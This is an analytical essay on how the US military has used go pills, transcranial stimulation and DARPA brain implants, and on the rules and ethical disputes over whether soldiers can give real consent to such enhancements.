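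The pilots' lawyers disagreed, arguing that the drug might have clouded the men's judgement and that the men had felt compelled to take it or lose the mission. AVweb's *…As "Go Pills" Fuel Military Pilots* relays an ABC television report that Schmidt took a pill about an hour before he saw the firing. The Navy guide says the drug takes 45 to 60 minutes to work, so if ABC was right, the drug was probably just taking effect when he saw the firing.

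The best medical support for the defence comes from the same guide, which lists "channelized attention" (fixing on one thing and missing others) among Dexedrine's side effects. Schmidt's behaviour could fit that description. But according to the guide, side effects are expected mainly at higher doses, and the Canadian board attributed the same behaviour to expectation and missing information. Ordinary fatigue could also have contributed. A drug screen can detect the drug but not whether it changed a decision. Nobody proved that the drug impaired either pilot, and it seems unlikely to have been the main cause, although the evidence does not rule out a small effect.

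The Air Force charged both men with involuntary manslaughter, aggravated assault and dereliction of duty, and each faced up to 64 years in prison. It dropped the manslaughter and assault charges in June 2003, after a preliminary hearing that January. Umbach received a reprimand and retired, according to Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm*. Schmidt's case ended in a non-judicial hearing before a general, so no court martial ever ruled on the amphetamine defence. The general found him guilty of dereliction of duty in July 2004, reprimanded him and fined him more than $5,000.

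### What the pilots signed

The lawyers' claim about pressure does not depend on whether the drug affected anyone's judgement, and the military's own paperwork gives it some support. The Virginian-Pilot reported that the Air Force and Navy used the same consent form. The version in the Navy guide promises free choice and no punishment, but adds that "safety considerations may compel my commander", on the flight surgeon's advice, to decide whether a pilot who declines the drug "under circumstances where its use appears indicated" is "unfit to fly a given mission".

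One can defend this sentence on the grounds that a pilot too tired to fly safely should stay on the ground, and no consent form should prevent a commander from making that decision. But a rule about tiredness would apply to every tired pilot. Under this form, only a pilot who refused the pill risked losing the flight, so two equally tired pilots could be treated differently.

The form also misstated the drug's purpose, describing Dexedrine as a treatment for the symptoms of "chronic fatigue". Elsewhere the Navy guide defines chronic fatigue as a medical or psychological problem, such as depression, and uses "operational fatigue" for tiredness from continuous flying. By those definitions, a pilot who consented was agreeing to treatment for a condition he probably didn't have. This may only have been careless drafting, but informed consent requires an accurate account of what the drug is for.

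It is hard to tell how often pilots were kept from flying because they refused stimulants. In a news report reposted by Rave Radio, Umbach's lawyer, David Beck, claimed that the Air Force stopped pilots from flying if they refused. An Air Force spokeswoman replied that use was voluntary. Captain Marc Garceau, who took two pills on a 13-hour flight from Europe to Florida in 2002, told Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for US forces, that many of his fellow pilots had decided they didn't need them. Pilots in that squadron could evidently refuse, though refusing is much easier on a ferry flight than on a combat mission.

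Air Force doctors defended the policy. Colonel Peter Demitry, a fighter pilot and the service's assistant deputy surgeon general, called the pill an "insurance policy" and stressed that a pilot alone in the cockpit decided whether to take it. Colonel Philip Le Kier, the chief of aerospace medicine for the Air Force in Europe, had received only about a dozen requests for the pills in a year and did not think the doses posed a risk of addiction. Russell Rayman, a former Air Force flight surgeon, rejected comparisons with airline pilots, who can share the flying and leave their seats.

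They also argued that fatigue was the bigger danger. Elliott reported that it contributed to 391 Air Force accidents between 1991 and 2002. A spokeswoman quoted in the Media Awareness Project's *Drugs In Air Force* gave a figure of nearly 100 mishaps and said that the service had never attributed a crash to stimulants. The two totals may count accidents of different severity. Either is a good reason to take fatigue seriously, but neither shows how many accidents a pill or a better schedule would have prevented.

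Pilots came under pressure before the flight, when they signed the form and accepted the tablets knowing that a commander could replace anyone who declined. The doctors' emphasis on the cockpit, where nobody could make a pilot swallow a tablet, therefore answers only part of the objection.

The Navy's experience suggests that the form had little effect on how many pilots took the drug. In the two years after the Navy authorised Dexedrine, its doctors prescribed it for three flights, none from an aircraft carrier. Charles Sipe, a retired Navy captain who had flown patrols of 10 to 12 hours during the Cold War, told Bonné that taking a pill when too tired to fly was "a bad idea". The Navy still planned to tighten its rules in 2003 by moving approval up one level, from the squadron commander to the air wing commander.

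### A mission under the special operations rules

Air Force Special Operations Command flies some of the service's longest and least predictable missions. Its rules are in Air Force Special Operations Command's *Aeromedical Special Operations* (2022), Instruction 48-1010, as changed in May 2023. Paragraph 3.6 covers go pills and no-go pills, and the separate paragraph 3.7 deals with devices. Suppose that a transport crew has to take off at dusk, fly for 14 hours and deliver a team before dawn. The rules would apply roughly as follows:

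1. Before the deployment, the wing and the base's chief of aerospace medicine write a fatigue plan for this type of mission. The commander first has to try better scheduling, rest and extra crew. The instruction rules out pills as a solution for staff shortages or poor planning.
2. The flight qualifies because it lasts more than 12 hours in an aircraft with several crew. A working day of more than 16 hours would also qualify, as would more than eight hours in a helicopter or single-pilot aircraft. So would a combat mission for which the crew must switch from days to nights at 12 hours' notice.
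3. The command's operations directorate approves the use of go pills. The sample authorisation form lists each person by name for up to six months. A flight surgeon confirms the ground tests, and a senior commander certifies that the crew will use other ways of managing fatigue as far as possible.
4. Each crew member must have taken a ground test, after counselling on off-label use and signing a consent form. New aircrew do this in the first weeks of technical school, before they are flying.
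5. Each crew member decides with the flight surgeon whether to use dextroamphetamine or modafinil. The authorisation form describes this as "completely voluntary".
6. After the mission, staff may collect unused tablets. A quarterly report counts the doses that they gave out and got back.
7. At least every six months, doctors and a commander's representative review how much people used, whether it worked and what side effects they had.

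Drone crews in this command may not use go pills, and nobody may use them for parachuting or diving. The U.S. Air Force's general manual is looser in two respects. It lets a wing commander authorise the pills after consulting the base's senior aerospace doctor, and it refers drone crews to the list of approved medicines instead of excluding them. It is more specific about consent, requiring aircrew to sign separately for the ground test and for operational use, with a new signature for each drug and dose. Doctors then record spoken consent for later uses.

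Approval now comes from a higher level than in 2002, and doctors have a regular way to notice heavy use. Paragraph 3.6 also omits the old form's warning about fitness to fly, although it refers readers to a medical website for the consent forms themselves. Other parts of the scheme protect people less than they seem to. In 2002 pilots had to return unused pills, but now staff "may" collect them.

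The ground test is conveniently timed because nobody loses a day's flying. But trainees are asked to consent in their first weeks of technical school, when refusing may seem especially risky. Those who have never flown a 14-hour mission also have little idea what the pill would be for. The general manual partly solves this by requiring a second signature when they have a real mission ahead of them.

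More seriously, the six-monthly review is supposed to identify "groups or individuals that appear to be under- or overusing" the drugs. Doctors have good reason to look for overuse, but if taking the pills is voluntary, it is unclear what underuse by an individual could mean, and someone who always declines might reasonably worry about appearing in the report. In the Air Force's general manual, the same review covers specialties and units. That is better, because the review can still reveal a squadron with a supply problem without singling out a person who said no.

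Now suppose the same crew is well rested and flies for six hours by day. Like the general manual, paragraph 3.6.5.2 still allows go pills if they would be "beneficial to the mission". The base's doctor has to coordinate with the command's chief of aerospace medicine, who should consult the operations directorate. The paragraph sets no minimum flight length and doesn't define "beneficial". Giving this crew the pills would be cognitive enhancement, and the evidence for it is the 5 per cent gain in rested volunteers. The extra consultation is a useful check on medical risk, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the crew that the purpose has changed.

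### What is left after one day and two

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. If the half-life is *h* hours, the fraction left after *t* hours is 1/2 raised to the power *t/h*. According to the Navy guide, temazepam and dextroamphetamine both have half-lives of about ten hours. Modafinil's half-life is typically about 15 hours.

| Drug | Half-life | Left after 24 hours | Left after 48 hours |
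|---|---|---|---|
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 hours | 19% | 4% |
| Modafinil | 15 hours | 33% | 11% |
| Temazepam | 10 hours | 19% | 4% |

These percentages are for a single dose, but aircrew often take several. The Navy's schedule from 2000 allowed one 5-milligram tablet, another after 15 minutes and then one every two hours, up to 30 milligrams in a day. A pilot who took all six tablets as fast as the schedule allowed would have about 22 milligrams in the body after the last one. A day later, about 4 milligrams would remain, nearly a full tablet's dose.

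The calculation also helps explain why the rules ground people after a no-go pill. Special Operations Command keeps them from flying for 12 hours after taking temazepam, after which about 44 per cent of the drug remains. The Navy's rule was seven hours, which leaves about 62 per cent. In the Gulf, Air Force doctors recommended 12 hours, but pilots in the F-15 squadron began planning flights after six to eight hours. None of them reported a hangover or memory loss, although people may not notice memory loss caused by a sedative.

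A drug's half-life measures how fast it leaves the body, not whether the person has recovered from lost sleep. A pilot who stays awake for 34 hours on dextroamphetamine still has to recover from those hours without sleep, and may feel their effects more as the drug wears off. According to the general Air Force manual, only restorative sleep eliminates fatigue. Dependence can also persist long after the last dose has gone, so a low level in the blood does not rule it out. The manual warns that airmen may come to depend on go and no-go pills to the exclusion of every other way of managing fatigue. To detect this, doctors would have to look at how often people ask for the pills and how they sleep without them.

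Britain put more emphasis on sleep in the Falklands War of 1982, when its doctors used sedatives to regulate pilots' rest. A sedative treats the cause of fatigue by helping a pilot sleep before the next mission, whereas a stimulant only hides the fatigue for a few hours. But a sedative cannot help a pilot who is already eight hours into a flight, and it works only if the force has enough crews to keep each one on the ground until the drug wears off. Choosing between the two drugs is therefore partly a decision about how many pilots to employ. The F-15 squadron had 1.25 pilots for each aircraft, and its commander thought the ratio should have been higher for combat.

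## 2002 to 2020: brain stimulation, implants and the rules for research volunteers

Go pills keep crews awake but can stay in the body for days. By the early 2010s, the Air Force Research Laboratory was testing whether a weak electric current through the scalp could keep people awake without a drug. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range research, was paying for brain implants, and later for brain interfaces that would need no surgery. Nearly all of this was formal research, so the volunteers had stronger rights than a pilot who signed for a go pill.

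### How transcranial direct current stimulation works

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) uses a small battery-powered device to pass a steady current between two electrodes. One is on the scalp, and the other may be on the head or arm. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Use in Warfighting* (Davis and Smith, 2019) gives the standard explanation of how it works. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire, but it slightly shifts the resting voltage across their membranes, so cells under the positive electrode (the anode) respond more readily to their normal inputs. Effects that outlast the current may come from changes in the connections between cells.

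Researchers disagree about how much of the current reaches the brain. Davis and Smith put it at about half. *A novel tDCS control condition using optimized anesthetic gel* cites more recent measurements in which most of the current runs through the scalp instead. *Predicting neural responses to intra- and extra-cranial electric brain stimulation* estimates from modelling that 1 milliampere (mA) produces a field of 0.2 millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm) in the human brain, so the usual 2 mA should produce about 0.4 mV/mm. A common rule of thumb is that 1 mV/mm is enough to bring brain cells into a shared rhythm, though experimenters have recorded some effects at 0.2 mV/mm.

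The electric field in the scalp can reach 20 millivolts per millimetre, strong enough to make nerves there fire. *Reinterpreting published tDCS results* proposes that nerves of the head and neck account for some of the effects researchers have attributed to the brain region under the electrode. If so, a headset might work partly by irritating the skin, and its exact position would matter less than its makers suppose.

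### The Air Force experiments

The laboratory first tried to counter the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention that sets in when someone watches a screen for rare events. In *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)* (2014), 19 people did a long monitoring task and received real stimulation early or late in the session, or sham stimulation. They detected more targets with real stimulation. Davis and Smith list the dose as 1 mA for 10 minutes and add that reactions were slower, which would matter to anyone who has to act on what they see.

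*A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine* (2014) examined stimulation during sleep loss. Three groups of ten people stayed awake for 30 hours. One group received 2 mA over the front of the brain for 30 minutes and chewed placebo gum, another received caffeine gum and sham stimulation, and the third received placebo gum and sham stimulation. Stimulation prevented the decline in vigilance, and people who received it felt less tired than those in the other groups. Caffeine did about as well as stimulation on short-term memory and reaction time.

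According to NDTV's *Half an hour of brain stimulation on sleep-deprived military staff*, the stimulated group scored about 60 per cent on the vigilance test at 8 a.m., against 30 per cent for the others. The gap is large, but with ten people in a group, a few unusual results could account for much of it. The benefit of caffeine had worn off after two hours, but a real crew would have had more coffee at that point.

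A larger follow-up kept five groups of ten awake for 36 hours and gave the current or caffeine at either 6 p.m. or 4 a.m. M3 India's *Transcranial direct current stimulation versus caffeine as a fatigue countermeasure* (2017) describes the current as "comparable or possibly more beneficial" relative to caffeine, because its effect lasted longer and mood held up better. The press had made a stronger claim for the first trial.

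### What replications and reviews found

Other groups obtained mixed results. *Impact of neuromodulation on excessive daytime sleepiness* describes a trial in which 23 sleep-deprived people received both real and sham stimulation. The real current reduced physiological signs of sleepiness and prevented a drop in vigilance, though participants' own ratings did not improve by a statistically significant amount. But stimulating a different frontal region in 97 people had no detectable effect on the vigilance decrement. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* lists several positive studies and a substantial number that found no effect.

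The reviews that pool many trials also disagree. Horvath (2015), in *Quantitative review finds no evidence of cognitive effects*, ran 59 analyses of single-session tDCS in healthy adults and found no significant effect in any of them. A later review limited to attention, *Effects of publicly available non-invasive brain stimulation on attentional functions*, combined 58 randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.24 standard deviations. At that size, a typical stimulated person would do better than about 59 per cent of unstimulated people, compared with 50 per cent if stimulation had no effect. The review also found publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller.

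Nobody has found brain stimulation settings that work reliably. A team that included US Army scientists analyzed 721 results from 106 reports, comparing ten features of the stimulation and the study design. Hardly any of these features predicted success across different kinds of task.

The sleep-loss trials all tested a fatigue countermeasure, but the Army's aeromedical laboratory tested enhancement in soldiers whose activity monitors showed they were rested. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations Associated with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation for Enhancement*, gave 27 soldiers 2 mA for 30 minutes in each direction, plus sham stimulation. With the anode over the left side of the forehead, men reacted faster on an attention test, and women got better at telling targets from distractions. Reversing the current made working memory worse.

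The soldiers also took more risks with the anode in that position, and this was the strongest effect Duffy and colleagues reported. Risk-taking was a secondary question in a study that measured many things, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. But it raises a concern similar to the wartime one about Benzedrine and judgement. A service that tested only attention and reaction time would miss an effect like this.

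The same laboratory also stimulated aviators in a flight simulator. Feltman and Kelley (2024), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation and aviator performance during simulated flight*, think the current may help pilots keep some mental capacity in reserve for an emergency, but the groups did not differ on any secondary measure.

tDCS may help some tired people stay attentive for a few hours. The evidence for giving it to rested personnel is weak, and weaker still for anyone whose job depends on caution.

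### DARPA's implants

DARPA's work on brain-computer interfaces began in earnest with a programme in 2002. According to budget documents quoted in *Brave New World* (White 2008), that programme's successor aimed to "improve warfighter performance on the battlefield" and to build better artificial limbs for injured veterans. In 2000, scientists at Duke University had recorded signals from a monkey's brain and used them to control a robotic arm 950 kilometres away. In 2007 Duke and DARPA received a joint patent on related technology, which listed weapons among the possible uses.

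In 2013 DARPA announced two programmes for implants that would treat the wounded. Restoring Active Memory (RAM) was for people whose brain injuries had damaged their ability to form memories. DARPA counted about 270,000 service members who had suffered traumatic brain injuries since 2000. Systems-Based Neurotechnology for Emerging Therapies (SUBNETS) was for depression, post-traumatic stress and similar conditions. Both programmes aimed to build closed-loop devices that would correct faulty brain activity with a pulse of current.

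Most volunteers for RAM were civilians with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had already implanted electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures started, and the patients agreed to do memory tests while they waited in hospital. Early results were discouraging. In 2016 a team reported that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region, both central to memory, made 49 patients remember less.

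The timing of stimulation turned out to be important. Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania recorded patients' brain activity as they studied lists of words, and trained a program to recognise activity that predicted the patient would forget a word. The system stimulated the brain only when it detected that activity. In 25 patients, stimulating the side of the temporal lobe raised recall by about 15 per cent, so someone who normally remembered four words from a list would remember 4.6 on average.

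A team from Wake Forest and the University of Southern California instead played back a version of the patient's own firing patterns from successful attempts. In 2018 it reported memory gains of 35 to 37 per cent in a small group. The most relevant result came in 2023, when Kahana's group improved recall by 19 per cent in eight patients with a history of moderate or severe brain injury. RAM did not produce an approved implant, but a company Kahana co-founded is trying to develop one.

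SUBNETS relied largely on the same kind of patient. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), identified brain activity that rose and fell with a patient's mood, and found that stimulating an area just above the eyes lifted the mood of patients who had been fairly depressed. A team in Boston sped up 21 patients' performance on a task that required ignoring distracting information. SUBNETS also ended without an approved device. In 2021, UCSF researchers building on this work used a closed-loop implant to treat a woman whose depression had not responded to any other therapy. Her symptoms went into remission, but a single case is not enough to tell how often the treatment would work.

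### Faster learning and interfaces without surgery

DARPA's next two programmes were openly for healthy people. Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT), which began in 2016, tried to speed up the learning of skills such as foreign languages and target recognition. The Air Force already had some evidence that brain stimulation could help with training. Davis and Smith cite an experiment in which people who received 2 mA of tDCS during training were 25 per cent more accurate at finding targets after 90 minutes than people who trained without it.

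TNT researchers stimulated nerves outside the brain, especially the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem through the neck and has a branch in the outer ear. Signals along it trigger the release of chemicals that help the brain strengthen connections. DARPA hoped for gains of about 30 per cent. In the best-known human result, published in 2020, 36 English speakers learned to tell apart the four tones of Mandarin. Those who received ear stimulation too weak to feel, timed to the two easier tones, classified tones about 13 per cent better than the comparison group. Timing the stimulation to the harder tones did not help. TNT does not appear to have produced a learning aid for general military use, but research on ear stimulation has moved closer to field conditions. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance* (Passi, Närväinen and colleagues, 2026) studied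 it during a military exercise with acute loss of sleep.

Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), announced in 2018, was more ambitious. DARPA wanted able-bodied service members to control drone swarms or cyber defences through a two-way brain interface. The device had to handle 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of tissue and respond within 50 milliseconds. Six teams tried combinations of light, ultrasound, magnetic fields and electric fields. Some teams kept their devices entirely outside the body, while others planned to deliver tiny particles or genes that would make brain cells easier to detect and influence.

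Most N3 experiments used animals or laboratory models. In 2022, researchers led from Rice University used a magnetic field to make genetically modified fruit flies spread their wings in under a second. DARPA had planned human tests for the final phase, but there is no published evidence that an N3 device met its targets in people. The term "nonsurgical" also understates how invasive the methods that alter cells are. A gene therapy could not be removed after a shift, as a wearable device could, and might be harder to reverse than an implant.

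### Why patients tested devices meant for soldiers

Opening a healthy person's skull can cause bleeding or infection, and an ethics review board would be unlikely to accept that risk for a modest gain in memory. An epilepsy patient has already accepted the operation for medical reasons, so a memory test with a few pulses of current adds relatively little risk. *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a RAND study (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), notes that electrodes outside the skull are safer but pick up a muffled signal. N3 aimed to get a clear signal without opening the skull.

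The arrangement protected healthy troops, but it meant the results might not apply to them. Surgeons had placed the electrodes to find seizures, and the best sites for that may be poor ones for improving memory. Many patients also started with memory problems, so they had more room to improve. A device that restores lost recall might do nothing for a healthy analyst, or might make memory worse, as the early RAM experiments did.

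Patients' interests also only partly overlapped with the Pentagon's. A woman with quadriplegia used a DARPA-funded implant to fly a simulated F-35 fighter. She was a willing volunteer, but controlling a fighter was more obviously useful to the Air Force than to someone who could not move her arms. Binnendijk and colleagues advise the Pentagon to start with medical and non-invasive uses, partly because this could help overcome distrust among infantry. That may be sensible, but patients should know if their treatment is also meant to make the technology acceptable to other people.

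### The rules for research on service members

Two sets of rules cover a soldier who volunteers for this kind of experiment. One is a statute, section 980 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which bans funding experiments on people without prior consent. A legal representative may consent for the subject only if the research is meant to benefit the subject.

In 2001 Congress allowed the defence secretary to waive the consent requirement for a specific project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, provided that the project may directly benefit the subject and follows all other laws. The usual example is an emergency treatment for unconscious casualties. The waiver seems a poor fit for enhancement, since a rested soldier has no condition to treat. But the law does not define "directly benefit", and an official might argue that sharper attention is a benefit. Since December 2023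 the secretary has been able to delegate the decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also oversees DARPA. An official responsible for developing technology may therefore decide whether a project needs consent.

Section 980 covers only an "experimental subject", which leaves another gap. The Pentagon applies the term to research in which researchers do something to a person mainly to measure its effect. Sending a current through a soldier's head clearly qualifies, but recording brain activity while the soldier does ordinary work may not, because the researchers are only observing. In that case section 980 would not apply, and an ethics board could waive consent under the general rules for low-risk research.

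Most of the detail is in Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02, which puts the Nuremberg Code's demand for voluntary consent into working rules. The 2011 version governed most of the experiments described here. Its main protections for service members were as follows:

- **Board approval.** When the ethics review board judges whether a study's risk is minimal, it cannot use the dangers of military life as the baseline. Researchers therefore cannot argue that a shock to the scalp is trivial for someone who may be shot at.
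- **Superiors.** Besides staying away from recruitment, officers and senior non-commissioned officers may not influence their subordinates' decisions. Florida Atlantic University notes that they must have a separate chance to take part themselves, and that an independent ombudsman attends when researchers recruit a percentage of a unit.
- **Pay.** Someone on duty can receive up to $50 for each blood sample and, in general, no other payment. Off-duty volunteers can receive more, but the money cannot come directly from federal funds. This prevents double pay and reduces the temptation to take risks for cash.
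- **The monitor.** A study with more than minimal risk needs a research monitor who is independent of the team. Besides halting the study or removing a participant, the monitor can take any other step to protect people until the board can assess the problem.

These are good rules, and they address several failures at Edgewood, where nobody outside the programme could stop a test. The rule on superiors limits pressure from higher ranks, but it cannot prevent pressure from comrades in the barracks afterwards. That matters most in small, close units such as special operations teams. The limits on pay depend more on duty status and the source of the money than on the amount. Each soldier in the Army's tDCS study could receive $1,200 for completing it, more than half a month's basic pay for a private. A board can find that sum reasonable for many hours of work, but a young soldier might still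 find it hard to turn down.

The largest limit is that the rules apply only to research. Suppose a battalion's volunteers test a stimulation headset for a month, and the Army then decides it works and issues it. The commander, who had to stay away when they signed up, can now hand it out without a monitor, review board or consent form. The same is true of a device that only records, such as brain-sensing headphones. Soldiers would use a device longer and more often once it was issued, so rare or slow-developing harms would be most likely to appear after the people responsible for noticing them had left.

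### DARPA's ethics advisers

DARPA knew that its brain programmes would attract suspicion, and from the early 2010s it set up panels of outside experts in bioethics, law and neuroscience to advise on their ethical, legal and social implications. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at Georgetown University, served on one of these panels. For N3, DARPA also invited federal regulators and independent experts to comment while the teams were still designing their devices.

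Early advice can be valuable because changing a design is much easier than removing a feature from a finished product. An ethicist might ask whether the wearer can switch a device off, or whether it needs to store raw brain recordings. A review board usually sees only one study at a time and its job is to protect the people in that study, so it has no particular reason to ask what the Army will do with the device ten years later.

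But the panels could only advise. Nothing DARPA published gave them a veto over funding, a right to stop an experiment or a duty to report in public. In 2014 the National Academies, in a study DARPA had requested, recommended that military research agencies screen proposals for ethical problems and keep monitoring projects as they develop, but the agencies were free to ignore this. Binnendijk and colleagues were still suggesting in 2020 that brain-computer interfaces might warrant a dedicated oversight body for the whole Defense Department. Legal power to stop a study remained with the monitor, the review boards and, for medical devices, the FDA.

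### Removing an implant

McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2020) note in *The Effects of Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Sleep Time* that one tDCS session can increase arousal for up to 24 hours. This may help a crew on a night mission but be a problem when they try to sleep afterward.

An implant is much harder to undo. A surgeon can usually take it out, but the second operation has its own risks of bleeding and infection, and surgeons sometimes leave part of a wire in place because pulling it out would do more damage. Scar tissue also forms around a rigid electrode and can weaken the signal over months or years. The scar remains after the device is removed, so a surgeon who later puts a better implant in the same spot will be working with tissue that the first one changed.

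Leaving a dead implant in place may be safer than removing it, but it can rule out certain MRI scans or make them riskier. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) reports that makers design implants of this class to last 10 to 30 years and that many older ones cannot receive software updates. If an implant fails or needs a reset, the patient may need surgery. An insecure implant could therefore remain in someone's head long after its weaknesses became public, a problem that drugs never had.

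Users also risk losing whatever the device did for them. People with Parkinson's disease who rely on brain stimulation can deteriorate quickly when a battery fails. For a healthy user, the loss would be less dangerous but could still be serious. An operator who had spent five years controlling drones through an implant would lose the skill their career depended on if the implant failed or was removed.

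Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had such a loss. In 2010 she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista, an American company. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a handheld unit warned her when a seizure was likely so she could take medicine or get somewhere safe. She gained confidence and came to think of the device as part of herself. NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and the trial participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett resisted longer than the others and tried to buy hers, but it was removed.

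By the usual surgical standard, Leggett's case was a success because surgeons removed the device, but she described the removal as losing part of who she was. Her consent form had given her the right to leave the trial but not the right to stay in it. Most protections for volunteers are likewise designed for people who want to stop.

### When the maker fails

The Argus II, made by Second Sight of California, is the best-known abandoned implant. It was for people blinded by a retinal disease. A camera on the user's glasses sent images to a processor, which passed them to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light that helped them make out doorways or the edge of a pavement. European regulators approved it in 2011 and the FDA in 2013. More than 350 people received one.

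Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the next year. Users discovered that nobody could repair a broken processor, and some turned to each other for spare parts. One man whose doctors wanted to check for a brain tumour had trouble finding out whether an MRI scan would be safe. Everyone involved had followed the rules on approval and consent, but those rules did not require the company to set aside money for support or to publish enough of the design for somebody else to provide it.

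The Argus II was on sale for about eight years, and NeuroVista lasted about three years after Leggett's operation. A recruit who received an implant at 22 could still have it at 52. If military implants come from small, specialised companies, as many medical ones do, some of those companies will probably fail while their devices are in use.

### Who looks after the device after discharge?

Most enlisted personnel leave the forces while they are still young, so most of an implant's working life could fall after discharge. In a chapter of *Developing the Super Soldier* (Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal, 2018), James Ness and Steve Kornguth argue that society is responsible for service members' health from the day they join until "a normalized old age". They worry particularly about irreversible physical changes. Binnendijk and colleagues likewise want the government to plan for each stage, from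 the laboratory to veterans' care.

Existing duties of care would probably cover treatment for an infected implant, either under the Army's promise to research volunteers or through the Department of Veterans Affairs as a service-connected condition. But a worn-out battery in an implant that works well is not an injury or a disease, and neither is an expired software licence. If the implant was an enhancement, the veteran never had a medical need for it, so an official could reasonably ask why a health budget should keep it running.

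The service might also want the device returned or switched off if it contains secret technology or gives access to military systems. No US rule clearly settles whether a veteran could refuse. The civilian cases suggest that the service and the volunteer should agree in writing before the operation on who pays for repairs and removal, for how long, whether the volunteer can choose to keep the device, and who holds the designs if the maker closes. The service is the natural party to guarantee these terms because it chose the supplier and received the benefit, and because a 22-year-old volunteer cannot judge whether a start-up will still exist in thirty years.

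## The dispute over whether soldiers can consent to enhancement

Written consent to an implant protects a volunteer only if the volunteer could have refused. Ethicists disagree about whether people under command are free to refuse, and about what armed forces should do if they aren't. Some think nobody should ever order a soldier to accept an enhancement, while others think commanders may sometimes require one, as they require vaccination.

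### The same medical ethics in uniform

In 2008 a commentary in the journal *Nature* stated that US soldiers are legally required to take medication to improve their performance if ordered to. Annas and Annas replied that this "considerably overstates" the law, and that such orders would be wrong in any case. They argue that a doctor's duties come from the relationship with the patient, so they are the same in the military as in civilian life. Forcing a drug on a patient breaches those duties, and they hold that any order to do so is unlawful. They conclude that soldiers should take prescription drugs only voluntarily, on the advice of a doctor whom nobody can order to prescribe. Because current practice is ambiguous, they want the President or the defence secretary to put this in a directive.

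Annas and Annas are right that the *Nature* commentary was too sweeping, since troops must normally consent to go pills and investigational drugs. But commanders can and do order troops to take approved vaccines. Read literally, the rule Annas and Annas propose would probably end compulsory vaccination, which US forces have practised since 1777.

They describe three cases in which doctors put military necessity first: the interrogation of terrorist suspects, the force-feeding of hunger strikers at Guantánamo Bay and the use of antidepressants to keep troops in combat. The first two involve prisoners, and a doctor's duties to a captured enemy may not determine what the doctor owes a fellow soldier. The antidepressant case is closer to enhancement because the patient is a soldier whom the army wants back on duty.

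Annas and Annas also doubt that drugs are the right answer to fatigue. They compare pilots with hospital doctors, whose long hours became a public issue after an 18-year-old patient, Libby Zion, died in New York in 1984. Regulators responded by limiting trainees' hours, and by one estimate further limits would cost $1.7 billion a year. A stimulant is much cheaper, partly because the person who takes it bears the side effects. The drug may still be justified in some cases, but this is a good reason to ask what else the institution could have done before asking anyone to consent.

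### Ordering an enhancement like a vaccine

Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013), in *Enhanced Warfighters*, object that Annas and Annas overlook how little choice soldiers have in general. Armed forces regularly put the unit and the mission ahead of the individual, so a medical ethics built around the individual patient cannot be their only guide. The argument for compulsory enhancement runs roughly as follows:

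1. Command may order soldiers to train hard and to risk death for the good of the unit.
2. It may also order them to take an approved vaccine, which carries a small medical risk, because an unprotected soldier endangers others.
3. A low-risk enhancement protects the unit in a similar way.
4. Command may therefore order soldiers to accept it, within limits.

Lin and colleagues do not fully endorse this conclusion. They find public health a better model than ordinary medicine, but think it omits some protections that patients and research volunteers should keep. Michael Gross, a political scientist whom they quote at length, goes further. He asks why a commander may expose soldiers to great military risk for an important objective, but not to a similar medical risk.

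The limits come from a 2002 article on public health by James Childress and others. A compulsory measure must be likely to work, do more good than harm, have no effective alternative, burden people as little as possible and come with a public justification. Lin and colleagues relax several of these conditions for military use. In a dire emergency, for instance, they would accept weaker evidence that the measure works, and they would require only as much openness as military necessity allows. The limits then depend heavily on the judgement of the commanders they are supposed to restrain.

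Their main legal precedent is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a state that can make a man join the army and risk being shot can also make him accept a vaccine. Since Harlan used military service to justify vaccination, using vaccination to justify military orders is somewhat circular. Henning Jacobson also faced a much lighter penalty, a five-dollar fine, whereas the services court-martialled troops for disobeying orders to take the anthrax vaccine.

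In those trials, according to Lin and colleagues, prosecutors always persuaded the judge to rule on the lawfulness of the order and to exclude all evidence about whether the vaccine was safe, effective or necessary. Childress's conditions raise those same questions, so a soldier who thought a compulsory headset failed the conditions would probably have no chance to prove it at a court martial.

The third premise is the weakest. A sentry who falls asleep endangers the unit, so the comparison with vaccines is reasonable for some fatigue countermeasures. It works less well for cognitive enhancement, because a rested analyst who declines a memory aid is no more dangerous to colleagues than before anyone had one.

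### Can a device that increases autonomy be refused?

*Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* considers how an intervention may increase soldiers' autonomy, the ability to act for reasons of one's own, even though they may have had little power to refuse it. A brain-computer interface or stimulation headset could do this by improving attention, memory and judgement. The article compares the pressures on soldiers with those on prisoners, then tests three arguments that soldiers are not permitted to refuse.

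One argument is that soldiers owe the enhancement to their future selves, who would be more autonomous and so would have the better claim to decide. The article rejects this because a soldier is the same person before and after enhancement, and no current device changes anyone enough to give the later self the authority to decide.

It takes a second argument, about moral decisions, more seriously. If a soldier can choose between a familiar weapon and a new one that is equally effective against the enemy but less likely to kill civilians, the soldier ought to use the new one, however uncomfortable it feels. By the same reasoning, a soldier who makes life-and-death decisions ought to accept a device that would reliably improve those decisions. The Australian Army Research Centre's *soldier enhancement ethical risks and opportunities* offers some support, noting that a less tired soldier may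 make better ethical judgements.

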